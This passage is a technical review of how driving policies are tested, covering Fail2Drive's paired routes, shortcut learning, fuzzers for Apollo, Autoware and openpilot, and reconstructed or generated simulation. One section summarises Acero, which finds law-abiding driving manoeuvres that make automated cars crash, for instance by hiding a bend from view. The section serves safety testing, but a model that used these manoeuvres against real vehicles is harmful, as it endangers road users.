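Developers are not allowed to train on the benchmark's routes, scenarios or objects, but they may use models pretrained on outside data, such as a language model whose training text mentions deer.

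To check that the routes are solvable, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program that reads the true position of every object from the simulator. This expert succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so a driver with perfect information could have avoided nearly all the failures. This does not show that a driver with one camera could have recognised every hazard in time. Nor does the small gap show that the expert generalizes, because its developers wrote rules for the new scenarios.

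### The size of the gap

SimLingo, the vision-language-action model with a single camera, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones. The loss is 24.3 percentage points, or in relative terms

(79.3 − 55.0) / 79.3 = 30.6%

Its failure rate more than doubled, from 20.7% to 45.0%. The other six learned policies also did worse on the changed routes.

| Policy | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Points lost | Relative loss |
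|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |

The benchmark's headline figure, an average drop of 22.8%, is the mean of the relative drops in the last column. The average drop in percentage points is 15.0. Press coverage, such as that in the online technology magazine Futurism, repeated the 22.8% figure without explaining that it is relative.

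A small gap can reflect poor performance on the familiar routes. Orion has the smallest gap but completes only about half of those routes, and a policy that failed every route would have no gap. PlanT 2.0 has the largest gap but still does better on the changed routes than Orion, HiP-AD or SimLingo.

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each policy three times and averaged the results, but repeated runs do not add new places or obstacles. To see how much chance could matter with 100 pairs, suppose a policy fails only the changed route in 30 pairs and only the familiar route in 6. The loss is 24 points, with a standard error of

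√((0.36 − 0.24²) / 100) ≈ 5.5 points

Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain a gap as large as SimLingo's, though it could easily explain a difference of three or four points between two policies.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a later paper that uses Fail2Drive, explains that a route still counts as a success if the only violations are driving too slowly or leaving the route's lane. Slow driving can therefore lower the Driving Score without turning a success into a failure, which can explain why some Success Rates on this benchmark are higher than the matching Driving Scores.

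### Roads with no way through

For a closer look at the failures, Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the four policies that drove reliably on the familiar routes. They combined Driving Score (DS) and Success Rate (SR) into a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores, and it is zero if the policy completes no route. The table gives its value on the changed routes, with the relative change from the familiar routes in brackets.

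| Policy | Robustness | Visual, longitudinal | Visual, lateral | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

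The behavioural category has by far the largest losses, 53.6% on average. On its fully blocked routes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the ego vehicle should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score there, although its input gave the true position of every obstacle. TransFuser++, the only one of the four with lidar, lost least, at 26.7%, but it did not stop reliably either. In one run, its perception module correctly marked a vehicle across the road, but its planner still commanded full speed. In CARLA's standard scenarios, the car can always get past an obstacle, so the training data contains no example of waiting for one to go away.

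In the wall scenario, a large wall blocks the road. Four of the five walls show a photograph of a driving scene, and the fifth shows bricks. All four policies fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to zero, meaning none completed a wall route. SimLingo steered along the road shown in one photograph and identified a vehicle in the picture. At another wall, it tried to change lanes and crashed. The photographs cannot fully explain these failures, because the brick wall shows no road and the lidar on TransFuser++ measures distance regardless of what is printed on the surface.

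When pedestrians walk along the lane ahead, the ego vehicle should follow at a safe distance or overtake if there is room. The policies typically followed the pedestrians too closely and hit them when they paused. SimLingo slowed down but still collided in 87% of runs, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7. The text it generates while driving often described a car or cyclist that was not there. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed results.

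In the last behavioural class, a pedestrian crosses the road while the ego vehicle is passing a construction site. The training data includes examples of passing construction sites and of stopping for pedestrians, but none of stopping halfway past a construction site.

### Objects in plain view

In the lateral scenarios, the ego vehicle can pass the obstacle if the policy recognises that it has to. These scenarios are hard even with familiar obstacles, because the vehicle may have to move into the oncoming lane. Unfamiliar obstacles reduced the scores by about another third.

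The worst results came from custom obstacles, which are arrangements of objects that do not block the road in standard CARLA. Harmonic means on these routes were 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT 2.0, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. In one crash, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the perception module predicted no bounding box for it. An unusual visual style is unlikely to be the reason, because many of the objects come from the same source as CARLA's own.

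The construction scenarios offer the most direct evidence of what the policies respond to, because the testers removed one part of the scene at a time. Without the main warning sign, the harmonic mean of TransFuser++ fell from 33.2 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones instead. Without them, its score dropped from 100 to zero, even though the large warning sign was still in its lane and in its list of objects. Removing only the sign might not have revealed this weakness.

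Cars parked at unusual angles caused smaller losses. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted that the car was at CARLA's usual angle, whatever its real orientation. They sometimes passed it safely anyway, because the required path differed only slightly.

### What held up

The policies did much better on the longitudinal routes, where they only had to slow down or stop, with an average loss of 7.2%. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to misclassify the long-legged animals as pedestrians and drew its box around the legs, but braking for them still prevents a crash.

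Stickers, snow and other changes to stop signs did not affect three of the four policies. SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs, mostly because it stopped too far from the line, which is a violation in CARLA but not very dangerous. It is more worrying that SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car took the ego vehicle's right of way at a junction. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles do this.

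The policies also ignored most irrelevant objects, losing an average of 4.4% in the robustness category. SimLingo slowed down for a construction site in the next lane as if preparing to change lanes, but usually drove on. PlanT 2.0 swerved around the same site, and around a single mailbox on the centre line, although neither was in its way. Both policies drove about 10% slower on these routes. An unnecessary swerve can be dangerous if it takes the car towards oncoming traffic.

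### Familiar cues and free space

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the policies do not determine where the road is free. In their account, the policies learn associations such as "construction sign means change lanes". Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. As long as every construction site has a sign and a row of cones, a policy that reacts to the cones scores as well as one that recognises the blocked lane.

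Failure to perceive unfamiliar objects may explain some of the policies' errors, but PlanT 2.0 is strong evidence that it does not explain them all. PlanT 2.0 gets exact positions from the simulator, as the rule-based expert does, yet it lost more of its success rate than any sensor-based policy in the study. It could locate the objects but lacked a suitable response to them. For TransFuser++, the missing box around an obstacle in the lidar data supports perception failure as at least a partial explanation.

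An object-level planner also makes shortcuts easier to find. Its input is a list of objects, so a tester can add, move or delete one and check how the plan changes, without rendering a new image. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz had already used this method to find the sensitivity to cones in their open-loop study of PlanT 2.0. The mailbox on the centre line triggers the same reaction in closed loop, probably because it stands where CARLA would put a cone.

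It is less clear whether the policies fail because of how they learn or because of their training data. The four policies are built very differently but failed in the same categories, which points towards their shared training data. More varied obstacles in that data might remove some of the shortcuts without any change to the architecture.

### Planners in other unfamiliar settings

Other benchmarks use the nuPlan simulator to test object-level planners in unfamiliar situations. The best known, interPlan, tests planners trained on ordinary nuPlan recordings in rarer, more dangerous interactions. According to *G2DP* (2026), which tested a new planner on it, interPlan contains 335 handcrafted scenarios. The planner drove them without further training or tuning, so the test measures how well it copes with situations outside its training recordings.

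Other tests put a planner in an unfamiliar city, which is closer than a painted wall to what a company faces when it expands. *G2DP* converted drone footage of street traffic into nuPlan's format and ran the same planner in 411 of those scenes, again without retraining. Planners that imitate drivers in North America and Singapore can score highly there and then do much worse in German cities, especially among dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists. Imitation-trained planners also tend to keep drifting away from their intended path after small disturbances to the steering and speed. A planner trained by reinforcement learning has recovered better, presumably because it made and corrected such errors during training.

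These tests do not match each unfamiliar scene with a familiar one on the same street, so a lower score in a new city may reflect narrower roads or heavier traffic as well as unfamiliarity. Fail2Drive's pairs control for these differences much better, but its traffic is less realistic.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Policies have improved on Fail2Drive since April, but their success rates still fall by a similar proportion when the scenario changes. In June, *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for five policies that were not in the original study.

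| Policy | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 25.0 | 29.8% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 13.0 | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 | 17.6% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 21.1% |

The mean relative loss of these five new policies is 22.0%, almost the same as the original 22.8%, but the original average includes some weak policies. The four stronger ones had a mean loss of 26.1%, so the new policies do slightly better. Their average success on the changed routes is 67%, up from 58%. BridgeDrive, the best of the five, still fails on a quarter of the changed routes, compared with 5% of the familiar ones.

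BLUE is a modified version of SimLingo. On Bench2Drive, Ling and colleagues found that the text SimLingo generates before acting improved its driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%. They added a small network that decides, for every camera frame, whether to generate text or go straight to the driving plan. Success rose by four to five points on both halves of Fail2Drive, so the gap between them stayed about the same, and the model did not become noticeably less dependent on familiar scenes.

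A further round of training helped more. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive in CARLA, had an expert program take over around its failures, and trained it on the expert's corrections. It then succeeded on 80.0% of the familiar routes and 66.0% of the changed ones, a relative loss of 17.5%. On fully blocked roads it succeeded 80% of the time. Zhong and colleagues note that the training routes contained no such scenario, and suggest that SimLingo learned a general habit of slowing down when something is in the way. The gain may not be entirely due to the extra training, because they also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, although this made little difference in preliminary tests.

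The improvement was uneven. The policy's success rate was only 20% at the walls, and it fell from 100% to 40% when parts of a construction site changed. With custom obstacles, the policy succeeded on only 30% of both the familiar and the changed routes, so it drove poorly even though the changes did not lower its success rate. It also did worse than the original SimLingo in the robustness category, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to excessive caution near construction sites.

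*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest scores. Its system leaves the driving policy unchanged and adds programmed skills around it. A small vision-language model proposes a task, such as getting past an obstacle. A separate module plans a path from the measured size of the obstacle and the free space beside it, and the policy then resumes control. With this system, BridgeDrive succeeded on 99.0% of the familiar routes and 94.0% of the changed ones, close to the rule-based expert.

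That result doesn't fairly measure how the system handles unfamiliar situations, because Huang and colleagues used 68 of the 200 routes to develop the final version. Coding agents studied the system's failures on those routes and rewrote the skills, so the system had adapted to the benchmark even though the driving policy's weights stayed the same. On the 132 routes they had set aside, the system raised the success rate of another policy, AutoMoT, from 68.9% to 94.7%. This is better evidence, but they split the benchmark by route, not by class, so a set-aside route may belong to a class the agents had already worked on.

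An earlier version, frozen before any work on Fail2Drive, gives the cleanest comparison. Over all 200 routes, it raised AutoMoT's success from 64.0% to 82.0% and SimLingo's from 67.2% to 80.0%, though SimLingo also gained lidar data. Huang and colleagues report these results only for both halves together, so we cannot tell how much the gap between them shrank. The results do fit the diagnosis of Gerstenecker and colleagues. A module that calculates free space directly can treat a hay bale and a fire engine alike, since only the measurements differ. But much of that behaviour comes from programmed skills, so the learned policies themselves have not closed the gap.

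### How far the results carry

The paired routes are worst at isolating the effect of unfamiliarity in the scenarios with the largest performance gaps. In the animal scenario, something crosses the road on both routes, and only its appearance changes. For blocked roads, walls and pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route has no hazard. For the pedestrian at the construction site, the familiar route has the site without the pedestrian. A fall from 100 to zero in these classes therefore combines the effects of unfamiliarity and of adding a hazard to an easier drive. The expert's results show that the hazards were manageable, but the 53.6% loss in the behavioural category is not purely a generalization gap.

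Each class also has few routes. The class results of Zhong and colleagues add up to their overall scores if animals, custom obstacles and badly parked cars have ten pairs each and the other 14 classes have five. Their 80% success on blocked roads would then be four routes out of five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to over 99%. Removing a sign or a few cones affects only some of the five construction routes, so the swings from 100 to zero are good evidence that a shortcut exists but don't reliably measure how often it causes a crash. The wall result is firmer because four different policies failed on every wall.

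The overall average depends on which scenarios the designers chose. By the same count, 55 of the 100 pairs belong to the two categories in which the policies did well. More blocked roads and fewer altered stop signs would have produced a larger gap for the same policies. The 17 classes do not come from a record of what blocks real roads, so the 22.8% figure cannot be converted into a failure rate in traffic.

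Driving Score can also hide the failures the benchmark was built to find. At the walls, the policy of Zhong and colleagues succeeded on one route in five and still had a Driving Score of 68.5. If the successful run scored 100, the failed runs averaged about 61. Failed runs can score this high because a car that hits the wall can still finish the route once the simulator removes the wall. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested seven driving policies in seven families of CARLA scenarios and found that, within a family, the score can rank a policy that never stops above others that stop correctly. It recommends measuring separately whether a policy attempts a manoeuvre and whether it completes the manoeuvre without contact. When measured this way, learned policies rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic, even when they stopped at a blocked lane.

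All of these policies drive in one simulator, CARLA, and most learned from a small set of scenarios with a limited range of objects. A policy trained on millions of miles of real driving will have encountered many more kinds of obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to real roads, but they call robustness in CARLA a necessary condition for robustness in the real world. That claim is too strong, because a policy trained on real images could fail in CARLA only because the graphics differ from what it was trained on. The behaviour they tested still matters on real roads, where robotaxi companies have had to issue recalls over road closures and flooding. Real closures are easier in one respect, because a robotaxi can get help from a remote operator, while the policies in Fail2Drive have to recognise the problem and deal with it alone.

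## Tests of complete driving systems, from sensors to steering

A driving system can detect an obstacle and still hit it because two of its parts are incompatible. Autoware, an open-source driving system, measured the distance to obstacles from the centre of the car, and its planner did not account for the car's size. This usually did no harm on a straight road, but in a turn the edge of the bumper hit an obstacle that the system had detected. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) found this fault, which a test of perception or planning alone might have missed, by running the whole system in a simulator.

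Software and security researchers have tested several open-source systems this way. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware are modular systems for driverless cars. Both include learned components, but hand-written rules make the driving decisions, so neither is a learned driving policy. Their failures still show how learned and hand-written parts go wrong together. Another system, openpilot, is driver-assistance software that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Other researchers test end-to-end policies on camera images that they reconstruct from real drives or generate from scratch.

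### Searching for dangerous traffic

Most of the software tests use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs until some of them make it fail. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, applied it to Apollo 3.5. Their program varied how nearby cars accelerated, braked and changed lanes on a freeway and an urban road. A genetic algorithm kept the manoeuvres that left Apollo the least room, measured as

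safety potential = distance free of obstacles − distance needed for a comfortable stop

When the value was low, the program tried small variations of the same scenario. When it stopped making progress, it started again with manoeuvres unlike any it had tried. A crash counted as a fault only if Apollo had followed another car too closely or failed to give way.

In 20 hours of simulation, AV-Fuzzer found 13 such crashes. Adaptive stress testing found five in the same time, and random changes found one. Another 180 hours of fuzzing produced 46 more crashes, but all 59 were variants of the same five types:

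- A car overtook Apollo, cut in and slowed down, and Apollo did not brake early enough.
- Apollo kept to an outdated overtaking path after the cars around it had changed speed.
- A slow car drifted into Apollo's lane. In one run, Apollo put its speed at zero when it was really 4.56 metres per second. In another, Apollo predicted the car's path correctly and then planned to overtake across it.
- The car ahead hit a stationary car and stopped abruptly. Apollo started braking 7.3 metres away, at 41 kilometres per hour, and needed at least 8.75 metres to stop.
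- Two cars drove side by side, and Apollo perceived them as a single vehicle in the next lane.

Li and colleagues judge all of these crashes avoidable, based on their own review rather than a model of a competent driver. The crash after the abrupt stop is the hardest to avoid. Even with the braking implied by the 8.75-metre figure, Apollo would have hit the car at about 17 kilometres per hour, so it would have needed to steer around the car or leave a larger gap beforehand.

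DriveFuzz searches more widely, varying the route, the weather, the other vehicles and pedestrians, and patches of slippery road in CARLA. It records a fault when the ego vehicle hits something, breaks a traffic rule, or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason such as a red light. If none of these happens, it scores the drive by counting hard braking, hard acceleration, sharp turns and skids, and adding a penalty for passing close to other road users. It then builds the next scenario from the worst drive.

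Kim and colleagues tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with CARLA. They found 17 new faults in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA. Of the 30 faults in the driving systems, 17 were in planning, eight in perception, four in vehicle control and one in the sensor software. Six of the 30 never led to a crash in the tests. Three of those six left the car standing still, including one in which Behavior Agent treated a stop sign as a red light and waited for it to turn green.

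Four of the faults are more debatable. Neither system tries to dodge a car that approaches from behind or from the side, and Kim and colleagues count this as a missing safety feature. But under nuPlan's fault rules, a car hit from behind while keeping to its lane is not to blame.

DriveFuzz reproduced all five of AV-Fuzzer's crash types. Kim and colleagues argue from AV-Fuzzer's source code that it would miss about three-quarters of the faults DriveFuzz found, because it moves only two cars and checks only for collisions between vehicles. They did not run the two programs side by side. Totals from different fuzzers are also hard to compare. *SimADFuzz* (2024) reports 32 more unique violations than earlier fuzzers, but many violations may reflect only a few faults, since AV-Fuzzer's 59 crashes came down to five types.

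### Attacks within the traffic rules

Song, Ozmen and colleagues asked whether a hostile driver could cause a crash without breaking the law or damaging their own car. Their program Acero, presented in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), controls one car near the ego vehicle. That car has to obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid crashing, so a bystander would probably not recognise the attack.

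Acero records a fault if the ego vehicle leaves its lane, enters a forbidden area, or lets the time to collision (TTC) fall below the time a driver needs to react and stop. Its search caused faults in 341 of 7,000 test cases in CARLA (4.9%), 219 in openpilot and 122 in Autoware. The two systems faced different driving tasks, so these counts can't be used to judge which is safer.

In 57.8% of the successful attacks, the ego vehicle, driven by openpilot, hit a third vehicle. It hit a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5% and a fixed object in 7%. In the rest, it left its lane without hitting anything.

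Song and colleagues grouped the 341 attacks into 28 movement patterns and examined the cause of each. In 13 patterns, the attacking car blocked the ego vehicle's view. For example, it briefly hid a bend in the road, and openpilot kept going straight and hit a wall. They argue that a human driver would have seen the bend beforehand and remembered it, whereas openpilot used only a short history of camera images. Ten other patterns exploited perception errors, such as losing track of an obstacle, and the remaining five exploited planning errors.

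Many of the attacks depended on exact conditions. Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each pattern in 14 kinds of weather. On average, the attacks worked in 37% of the weather conditions against openpilot and 23% against Autoware. They worked about a quarter of the time when the attacking car's steering, throttle and brakes had random errors of up to 5%.

### Stopping for harmless objects

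A driverless car also fails if it stops for something that should not affect it, such as a cardboard box beside the road. The car may block traffic, never reach its destination, or brake so suddenly that the car behind hits it.

Tests that count only crashes miss this failure, and a search for crashes tends to move away from it. Suppose Apollo stops for no good reason with 10 metres of clear road ahead. A stationary car needs no distance to stop, so its safety potential is the full 10 metres, and AV-Fuzzer would treat the scenario as safe and search elsewhere. A timer like the one in DriveFuzz detects a stationary car, but somebody still has to decide whether the car had a reason to stop, because waiting is sometimes the right response, for instance on Fail2Drive's fully blocked roads.

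Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, decide before the test what counts as a failure. Their program, PlanFuzz, uses rules called planning invariants, which each specify a driving situation, limits on where other objects may be, and what the planner must still do. For example, one invariant requires the car to keep following its lane if every stationary object is outside the lane. PlanFuzz then varies the type, size, position and movement of objects within those limits. The planner fails if it stops or gives up a necessary manoeuvre.

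Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. They supplied the true position of every object, so perception errors could not explain the results. They found nine faults, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine can leave the car stopped permanently, one can stop it from making a necessary lane change, and one can make it brake hard for no reason.

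The simplest fault comes from a fixed safety margin. Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 metres clear of stationary objects on each side. If there are objects just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the space that the planner counts as free is

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

Apollo's planner treated an empty lane as blocked because the system's default car width is 2.11 metres. On a single-lane road, the car would stop and stay there. In another case, Apollo waited at a four-way stop for bicycles parked beside the road, as if they had arrived first and were about to cross.

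Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the faults with the complete driving systems in a simulator. In one test, Autoware was still waiting in front of an empty lane after about 30 minutes. The researchers also drove a real car with a lidar sensor between two roadside objects in a car park and fed the recording to Autoware. Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. Because a person was driving, the test did not show what the car would have done after that decision.

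Eight of the nine faults come from overcautious thresholds or rules, and one is probably an ordinary programming error. The cautious settings are hard to fix because smaller margins could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the situation, for example by reducing it at low speed.

PlanFuzz would need changes before it could test a learned policy. It guides its search by using the planner's source code to measure how close each calculation comes to triggering a stop. Without this guidance, the search took about 4.5 times as long on average. A neural network has no stopping conditions written in code, so Wan and colleagues suggest using its gradients instead. The invariants, however, do not depend on how the planner works.

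### Which parts failed

The four projects explain the causes of their faults in different ways, but the results roughly divide as follows.

| Test | Hand-written code or settings | Learned parts | Both, or not clearly either |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer, 5 crash types | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DriveFuzz, 30 faults in driving systems | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Acero, 28 attack patterns | 5 | 10 | 13 with a blocked view |
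| PlanFuzz, 9 faults | 9 | Not tested | 0 |

Kim and colleagues attribute 22 of the faults that DriveFuzz found to faulty logic, six to missing features and two to bad settings. Some of the faults were in perception. For example, Autoware detected traffic lights and signs but failed to match them to the right labels, so the car did not respond to them.

The table does not show that hand-written code fails more often than neural networks, because PlanFuzz bypassed perception and Behavior Agent is a hand-written program. By contrast, of the 13 patterns in Acero's attacks on openpilot, six exploited perception errors, seven blocked the car's view and none exploited a planning error.

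### Rebuilding a recorded drive

The fuzzers above used simulators built on video-game engines, whose graphics can cause errors in a policy trained on real images. To reduce these errors, researchers reconstruct real drives in 3D and then change what happens in them.

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a neural network that learns the colour and opacity of each point in a scene from the images of one drive. To produce a new image, the program follows a line from the virtual camera through each pixel and combines the colours along it. The model stores vehicles separately from the background, so a tester can remove a car or give it a new path.

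Ljungbergh and colleagues test driving systems on 14 recorded sequences from nuScenes, each about 20 seconds long. They remove the moving traffic and put one vehicle on a collision course, about four seconds from impact. This vehicle is either stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, oncoming in that lane, or crossing from the side. The simulator renders new images as the ego vehicle moves. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes.

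The scenarios and scoring are based on Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme for new cars. A policy scores 5 if it avoids the crash. Otherwise its score is

4 × (1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction)

with a minimum of zero. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end policies that drive from six cameras and also output the objects they detect. They ran each policy with and without a correction step, a conventional optimiser that moves the planned path away from where the policy expects other road users to be. Only UniAD normally includes this step. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule that braked for any object the policy detected less than two seconds ahead.

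| Driver | Crashes, stationary | Crashes, oncoming | Crashes, crossing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |

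Without correction, UniAD hit the stationary vehicle in 87.8% of runs. With a rule that used UniAD's own detections, the collision rate was only 9.6%. UniAD had usually detected the vehicle but planned a path into it anyway, much as PlanT 2.0 did with obstacles on Fail2Drive.

With the braking rule, the car always hit the oncoming vehicle, because avoiding it requires steering. Braking still reduced the impact speed by almost half, so with UniAD's detections the rule scored 1.80 in these scenarios, compared with 0.66 for the corrected UniAD. The correction step moves each point of the path separately, and in some runs this made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

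Newer policies have done better with oncoming vehicles. VaVAM, which builds on a model trained to generate driving video, scored 2.38 in these scenarios, according to *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025). The corrected VAD had scored 1.44.

### Attackers that change their plans

In NeuroNCAP, the other vehicle follows a fixed path. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster simulator in which hostile cars replan their attacks during the run. It represents a scene as millions of small, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. In one comparison, it rendered about 89 images per second, compared with 2.6 for NeuroNCAP's renderer on the same type of graphics card.

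A recording usually shows other cars from only a few angles, so they look wrong when the ego vehicle passes on a different side. Zhou and colleagues therefore insert cars reconstructed from photographs taken from every side. Their benchmark has more than 400 scenarios based on over 70 scenes from four datasets. Easy scenarios add little or no moving traffic to the recording, while the two hardest levels include cars that try to hit the ego vehicle.

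*MORE* (2026), which tests a newer policy in HUGSIM, sets out the score for each moment of a drive:

score = no collision × on drivable area × (5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 7

The simulator averages this over the drive and multiplies it by the share of the route completed. A policy that drives perfectly for a quarter of the route and then stops for good gets 25% of the maximum score, and one that never moves gets almost nothing. HUGSIM can therefore penalise overcautious driving, whereas NeuroNCAP cannot. All of NeuroNCAP's scenarios contain a real threat, so a policy that stops for everything would get the full score whenever stopping prevents the crash.

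HUGSIM remains difficult even for recent policies. *Latent-WAM++* (November 2026) reported an average route completion of 47.0% and a driving score of 30.1 out of 100 over 436 scenarios, nearly half of them from the two levels with hostile cars. The policy was not trained in HUGSIM, so its score may reflect unfamiliar images and camera views as well as poor driving.

### Are the images to blame?

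Ljungbergh and colleagues report that very close objects look distorted in their reconstructed images, and that image quality drops as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded path. A policy that crashes in these tests may have reacted to an image flaw that would not exist on a real road. Their renderer also cannot handle rain or pedestrians.

They first checked this by giving both policies the original images and then rendered copies of the same drives. UniAD's average planning error, measured three seconds ahead, rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and VAD's rose from 1.01 to 1.16. UniAD's object detection score barely changed, from 0.490 with real images to 0.489 with rendered ones, while VAD's fell 8%, from 0.449 to 0.413.

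This comparison covers only the original path, where the renderer works best. Ljungbergh and colleagues therefore measured how often the policies detected the inserted vehicle in the altered scenes. When a stationary vehicle was within 25 metres, each policy detected it at least 96% of the time. The lowest detection rate at that range for any type of scenario was 64%, for VAD with crossing vehicles 15 to 25 metres away, partly because VAD covers only 15 metres to each side. The standard was lenient, since a detection counted if it overlapped the vehicle's true position at all or was within 2 metres of it.

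Together with the braking rule, these checks make it unlikely that poor images caused most of the crashes into stationary vehicles. The evidence is weaker for moving vehicles. When an oncoming vehicle was within 15 metres, VAD's prediction of its position three seconds later was close enough only 65% of the time. An end-to-end planner also uses internal features of the image as well as the list of detected objects, and rendering errors could affect those features without changing the detections. Ljungbergh and colleagues did not stage the same conflicts with a real car, which would be the most direct check.

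Images are poor away from the recorded path, which is a bigger problem for policies that try to swerve. Without the correction step, UniAD and VAD hardly reacted to oncoming vehicles, so distortion during a swerve cannot explain why they never began one. A better policy would swerve, see the worst images at the most dangerous moment, and might crash because of them.

Zhou and colleagues tested rendered images with the camera shifted sideways, as in a lane change. No real photographs exist from those positions, so they compared the images' general features with those of real photographs from other positions. They used Kernel Inception Distance, which is lower when the two sets are more alike. On nuScenes scenes, HUGSIM scored 0.062 and the renderer behind NeuroNCAP scored 0.082. On scenes from Waymo's dataset, the scores were 0.077 and 0.094, respectively. The test used only two scenes from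 each dataset and only the front camera, and similar features do not guarantee that every lane line is in the right place.

HUGSIM forces the road surface to be locally flat, and another experiment removed this constraint. The images then matched real photographs slightly better near the recorded path, but in shifted views the distance rose from 0.196 to 0.249 and the road was visibly distorted. A developer who checked only the recorded path would have chosen the worse version for testing a car that changes lanes.

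Conventional simulators have errors too. In one DriveFuzz run, Autoware steered further and further left, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly and the car hit a building. Kim and colleagues found the cause by comparing the commands with the car's movement. AV-Fuzzer's main link to real roads is that two of its five crash types resemble accidents reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The resemblance makes the situations credible, but it does not show that the same software would have crashed on a real road.

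### Scenes that no car recorded

*Challenger* (2025) turns adversarial paths directly into driving video. It generates possible paths for a hostile car, then scores and refines them over several rounds, much like the path generators in earlier sections. It renders the result and filters the scenes to build the Adv-nuSc dataset. A finished video allows only an open-loop test of whether a policy detects the hostile car and plans a way around it. A closed-loop test needs a program that generates new images after every decision the policy makes.

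A world model is a neural network that learns how scenes change over time and can continue them in response to a driver's actions. Unlike a reconstruction, it can add things that no camera recorded in that place. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3 and generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it through driving inputs, scene layout or written prompts, and it can generate tornadoes, floods and animals, according to Remix Reality's *Waymo Builds a World Model to Simulate the “Impossible” on the Road* (2026). A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that older simulation models were limited by the data the company had collected on the road.

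In Waymo's demonstration, its driving system evades a car coming the wrong way. The simulation follows a real event at first and then continues with generated camera and lidar data. This is a company's example of one successful escape, whereas NeuroNCAP reports crash rates. Waymo's example does not show how often the driving system fails in such scenes, or whether it responds to generated data as it would to real data.

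The second question is harder to answer for a world model than for a reconstruction. Zhou and colleagues criticised the video generators of 2024 for producing scenes that changed inconsistently over time. If an oncoming car changes shape or disappears for a moment, a crash may be due more to the video than to the policy. Waymo's example starts from a real event, so the company could also generate the recorded part and compare how its driving system responds to the recording and to the generated version. It could not do this for a tornado that its cars have never encountered, because there is no recording to compare against.

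## Staged and reconstructed conflicts judged against a human driver

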